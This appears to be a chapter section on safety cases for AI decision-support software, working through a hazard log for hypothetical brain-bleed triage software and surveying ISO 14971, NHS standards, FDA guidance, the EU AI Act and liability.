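A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. A hospital that has run a silent trial, planted errors and decided when to suspend its software has plenty of evidence. It still needs the argument, because a board member or inspector could not tell from test results alone whether the software is safe to use. The same software in a second hospital needs a new safety case, because the scanners, staff and workload are different.

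### One hazard, worked through

Much of the work goes into the hazard log, which lists the ways the system could contribute to harm and what the organisation is doing about each. The entry below is for hypothetical triage software that moves suspected bleeds to the top of the queue and labels all other head scans "normal". The hospital reads 10,000 head scans a year, and about 100 show a thin bleed.

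| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software labels a scan with a thin bleed "normal" and leaves it low in the queue. |
| Causes | The software misses three in ten thin bleeds. Radiologists over-rely on the label, especially when the queue is long. Emergency doctors treat a clean report as permission to discharge. |
| Severity | Permanent brain damage or death |
| Likelihood before the control | About 6 patients a year (100 thin bleeds × 30% missed by the software × 40% accepted by the radiologist × 50% that nobody reverses in time) |
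| Control | The software marks suspected bleeds but never displays "normal". Any scan that has waited an hour goes to the top. |
| Evidence that the control works | In tests with seeded errors, radiologists missed 20 of 50 bleeds with the label and 12 of 50 without it. |
| Remaining risk | About 4 patients a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 5 |
| Owner | The head of radiology, who reviews the entry every quarter and after each update, and can suspend the software |

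The evidence that the control works is weak. Acceptance fell by 16 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2-point rise to a 34-point fall, even if every reading is treated as independent. The hospital can reasonably remove the label anyway, since doing so has almost no downside, but the entry should record that the benefit is unproven. Radiologists may also guess the missing label from a scan's place in the queue.

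The 50% is a guess, but it affects the result as much as any other number in the entry. The hospital could get a better estimate by checking how many patients with missed bleeds came back in time.

The harm to four patients a year has to be weighed against the harm that would occur without the software, because radiologists also miss bleeds on their own. Suppose they miss 20% of thin bleeds unaided and 8% when the software correctly flags them, as in the invented local test described earlier. Without the software, they would miss 20 of the 100 thin bleeds, and 10 patients would come to harm. With the software and the control, they would miss about 13, and 6 patients would come to harm. A safety case needs this comparison as well as the hazard entry, because most of the benefit goes to patients whose bleeds the software catches.

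### What "a clinician reviews the output" has to prove

Vendors and hospitals often list human review as a control and offer no evidence for it. But "a clinician reviews the output" is a claim about how people behave, and it depends on several smaller claims:

- The review takes place before anyone acts on the output. Timestamps can show this.
- The clinician looks at evidence that did not come from the tool. Viewing logs can show whether the radiologist opened the images, though not how carefully they looked.
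- Clinicians catch a known share of the errors this tool makes. Only a test with wrong outputs can show this.
- They still catch them a year later, which means repeating the test.

Evidence that a person reviewed the AI's output does not show that the review prevented harm. In the worked entry, a radiologist reviewed every scan from the start and still accepted 40% of the software's misses. At Kenwood High School, people reviewed the gun alert and correctly cancelled it, but police still handcuffed a pupil.

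The layout of a hazard log can hide the fact that a human review has not been tested. NHS England's template has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls", and the training firm Safehand reports in *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* that people interpret these terms in many different ways. In the worked example, a team that leaves the radiologist out of the initial risk would record 15 patients a year, while one that includes the radiologist's measured performance would record 6. A team that assumes the radiologist always catches the error would record zero and see no reason to test anything.

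### Standards that ask for the argument

ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate the severity and probability of harm, and compare the result with limits on acceptable risk that they set themselves beforehand. They then have to reduce the risk, verify that each control works, weigh the remaining risk against the benefit, and keep collecting information after the device is in use. The standard ranks safer design above protective measures, and protective measures above warnings and training. Removing the "normal" label is a design change, so it ranks above warning radiologists about the label.

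A manufacturer can measure how often its software misses thin bleeds, but it doesn't control how many scans a radiologist has to read at 11 p.m. England has one standard for manufacturers of health IT, DCB0129, and another for the organisations that deploy it, DCB0160. Both groups have to assess clinical risk, and both have clinical safety officers. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a manufacturer has to supply a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log that follows each hazard from detection to monitoring. For the worked hazard, the manufacturer would supply the 30% figure and the hospital would supply the 40% figure.

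The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018, and NHS England is revising them. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. NHS England says in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. Focus groups in 2025 asked for stronger monitoring after launch and consistently found the checks on compliance insufficient.

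The law only requires care organisations to "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, although NHS England's consultation page calls them mandatory and its guide for developers calls them legally required. Because of changes to the law in 2025 and 2026, revised versions could require care organisations to comply, and could bind IT suppliers too.

Neither ISO 14971 nor the English standards explain in detail how to argue that a machine-learning model is safe. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021) does so in six stages:

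1. Define the model's job and the setting it will work in.
2. Turn the hazards into requirements for the model, such as the share of thin bleeds it must detect on each make of scanner.
3. Show that the data suit those requirements.
4. Justify how the developers built and trained the model.
5. Test it on data they did not use for training.
6. Show that it works safely as part of the wider system.

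Each stage of AMLAS produces evidence that fits into a template argument. The third stage, which involves checking whether the data match the conditions of use, might have exposed the weakness of the kidney model that failed on PNG files. But AMLAS is mainly about the model, so the deployer still has to add evidence about operators.

The evidence also has to match what the software is allowed to do. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose classifying clinical AI into five levels, from supplying information to managing care autonomously, with each task classified separately. They also propose an "autonomy safety case" that links the software's authority to local evidence and remaining risk. Under this scheme, a safety case for software that advises a radiologist would not cover the same software preparing a discharge order for a doctor to approve.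 Software that issued the order without approval would need even stronger evidence. Liu and Liu say that independent researchers still have to test whether people classify systems consistently and whether using the scheme improves care.

### When the case is only paperwork

The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from military aviation. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They had left about 40% of the hazards open.

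Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. A hospital that has already signed a contract, announced the software and cut its night staff has a strong incentive to do the same.

Haddon-Cave nonetheless wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended shorter ones, written by the people who run the system, and suggested calling them "risk cases". Defenders can also point out that managers who do not write a safety case will still make assumptions, which nobody else can inspect. I find this argument persuasive only where somebody outside the project tries to refute the case.

 

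The hospital should pay an outsider to look for evidence against the safety case, and should record what they find next to the evidence for it. For the worked entry, an outsider would ask where the 50% came from and whether the fall in acceptance was chance. The hospital could also ask which decisions the safety case has changed. If it has never led the hospital to delay a launch, change a screen or add a member of staff, it is probably a formality.

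### What the FDA's guidance changed

American law excludes some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must:

1. not analyse medical images or signals;
2. work with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
3. support a health professional's decision;
4. let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

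FDA explains how it interprets these in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance. It issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and a minor correction on 29 January. FDA now deals with automation bias and urgent decisions under criterion 4, instead of under criterion 3 as in the previous version, from 2022.

Law firms disagree about how much this matters. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* holds that FDA retreated from both concerns, which would let more software escape regulation. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) finds the approach to urgent decisions unchanged, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* calls the updates incremental. Polsinelli, in National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), found the guidance generally softer but warned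 that urgent tools were still more likely to count as devices.

The text supports Covington and Cooley. Software must meet all four criteria, so failing the fourth has the same effect as failing the third. FDA says that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. FDA still warns that automation bias can cause errors of commission and omission. Its examples of regulated devices include software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke.

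FDA did relax its treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. It still considers such software to fail criterion 3, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, it would not enforce them against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar information. If the same software predicted an event within 24 hours, FDA would regulate it. Covington notes that FDA does not explain how a developer should judge whether only one option is appropriate.

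Cooley criticises FDA for citing only one paper, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. FDA could have cited much better evidence, including the mammography experiments described earlier. FDA's claim that urgency makes the bias worse is less well supported, because studies of time pressure have produced conflicting results.

The scan software analyses images, so it is a device regardless of FDA's position on urgency. A tool that checks typed notes might qualify for the exclusion, but that would not mean FDA has found it safe, because criterion 4 concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do. FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing, but it does not generally require proof that doctors actually review the recommendations. The hospital's own safety case may be the only place where that proof is required.

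The FDA may write new rules for generative AI, which produces text or images. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper and asked for comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's proposal to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

### Europe's duty to make people aware

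*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

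Awareness is a modest goal, since doctors did badly with flawed advice even after a 20-hour course on AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, fear that providers will treat the duty as one they can meet by notifying users in a paragraph of the manual. They argue that because the Act requires effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that make automation bias less likely. They also warn that a provider could comply by encouraging people to reject too many outputs, leaving the deployer and the people affected to bear the consequences.

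The Act places the explicit duty on providers, although deployers control many of the causes, such as workload and training. *Article 26* of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Laux and Ruschemeier think these duties should include making staff aware of automation bias, though Article 26 does not mention it.

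Enforcing any of this will be difficult. A single wrong decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine records such as timestamps. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also reports that effective oversight is hard to define. Tests with seeded errors would help, because they cover many decisions with known answers and take place before anyone is hurt. They can show how often a department accepts wrong output, but they cannot prove why a particular doctor accepted a particular error.

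These high-risk duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments also softened the duty to train staff, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

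The rules for medical AI may change again before 2028. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the European Commission has proposed making EU device law the main framework for medical AI. A hospital that signs a five-year contract now should require the vendor to supply test results, logs and notice of updates, regardless of the final rules.

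### Security operations and policing

Security teams rarely have to write a safety case. Under a recital in the AI Act, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components, which keeps many SOC tools out of the high-risk category. SOCs work mainly under internal policies and incident-response standards, such as the guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Europe's NIS2 Directive requires many organisations to send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, but this deadline does not help when an analyst has wrongly dismissed an attack on the software's advice.

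A SOC can fill part of this gap through its purchasing contract, which can give it the right to plant test attacks, see the original logs behind each verdict, and be told in advance when the model will change.

American police forces rely largely on internal policy, and courts examine a mistake only after the harm, as in the Osorio ruling. Europe's rules will go further. Article 26 forbids police to base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the output of a retrospective biometric search, such as a face search on old camera footage. But police could argue that a photo line-up supplies additional evidence, and the Osorio ruling leaves the same gap.

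Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police if they consider the requirement disproportionate. Even without an exemption, a lookalike may fool both officers if they compare the same two faces.

| Setting | Who usually examines the argument | What it could borrow |
|---|---|---|
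| Hospitals | Device regulators and clinical safety officers | The SOC's habit of rehearsing how to undo an action, and the courtroom's use of an opponent to attack the evidence |
| SOCs | Managers, auditors and customers | The hospital's hazard log with a named owner, and a silent trial before a new model may close alerts |
| Police and schools | Judges and lawyers, after someone has come to harm | A safety officer who can stop the tool, and the airport's planted tests |

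### Who is liable

Suppose a radiologist follows the software's "normal" label and a patient suffers brain damage. Liability rules vary between countries, but a court will usually ask whether the radiologist took reasonable care. Following the software is not a defence in itself, because the radiologist was supposed to make the decision. The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It may itself be negligent if it gave them too little time to check or ignored its own test results.

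The vendor may be liable if the software was defective or its instructions were misleading. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. In the United States, the vendor can often argue that the doctor was an intermediary between its product and the patient.

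*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that American provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for these devices' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is convincing for the software's miss rate, which a single hospital may need years to measure, but less so for the rate at which radiologists accept those misses, which depends partly on how the hospital organises their work. Whoever controls each cause in the hazard entry could reasonably be held responsible for it, so the vendor would answer for an undisclosed weakness in detecting thin bleeds and the hospital for an unmanageable queue.

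In security, the organisation that loses the data usually has to answer to customers and regulators, and its contract with the vendor often caps what it can recover. Individual analysts seldom pay for the loss. American police officers can claim immunity from some lawsuits, but the Osorio ruling shows that relying on a face match does not guarantee that immunity.

A hazard log can become evidence in any of these disputes. If a hospital recorded that its radiologists accepted 40% of the software's misses and then did nothing, the patient's lawyer could use that record as very strong evidence against it. Some managers may therefore prefer not to measure acceptance, which would leave the hospital struggling to show that it had any reason to trust its radiologists' review. The hospital would also lose the chance to find the problem before a patient was harmed.
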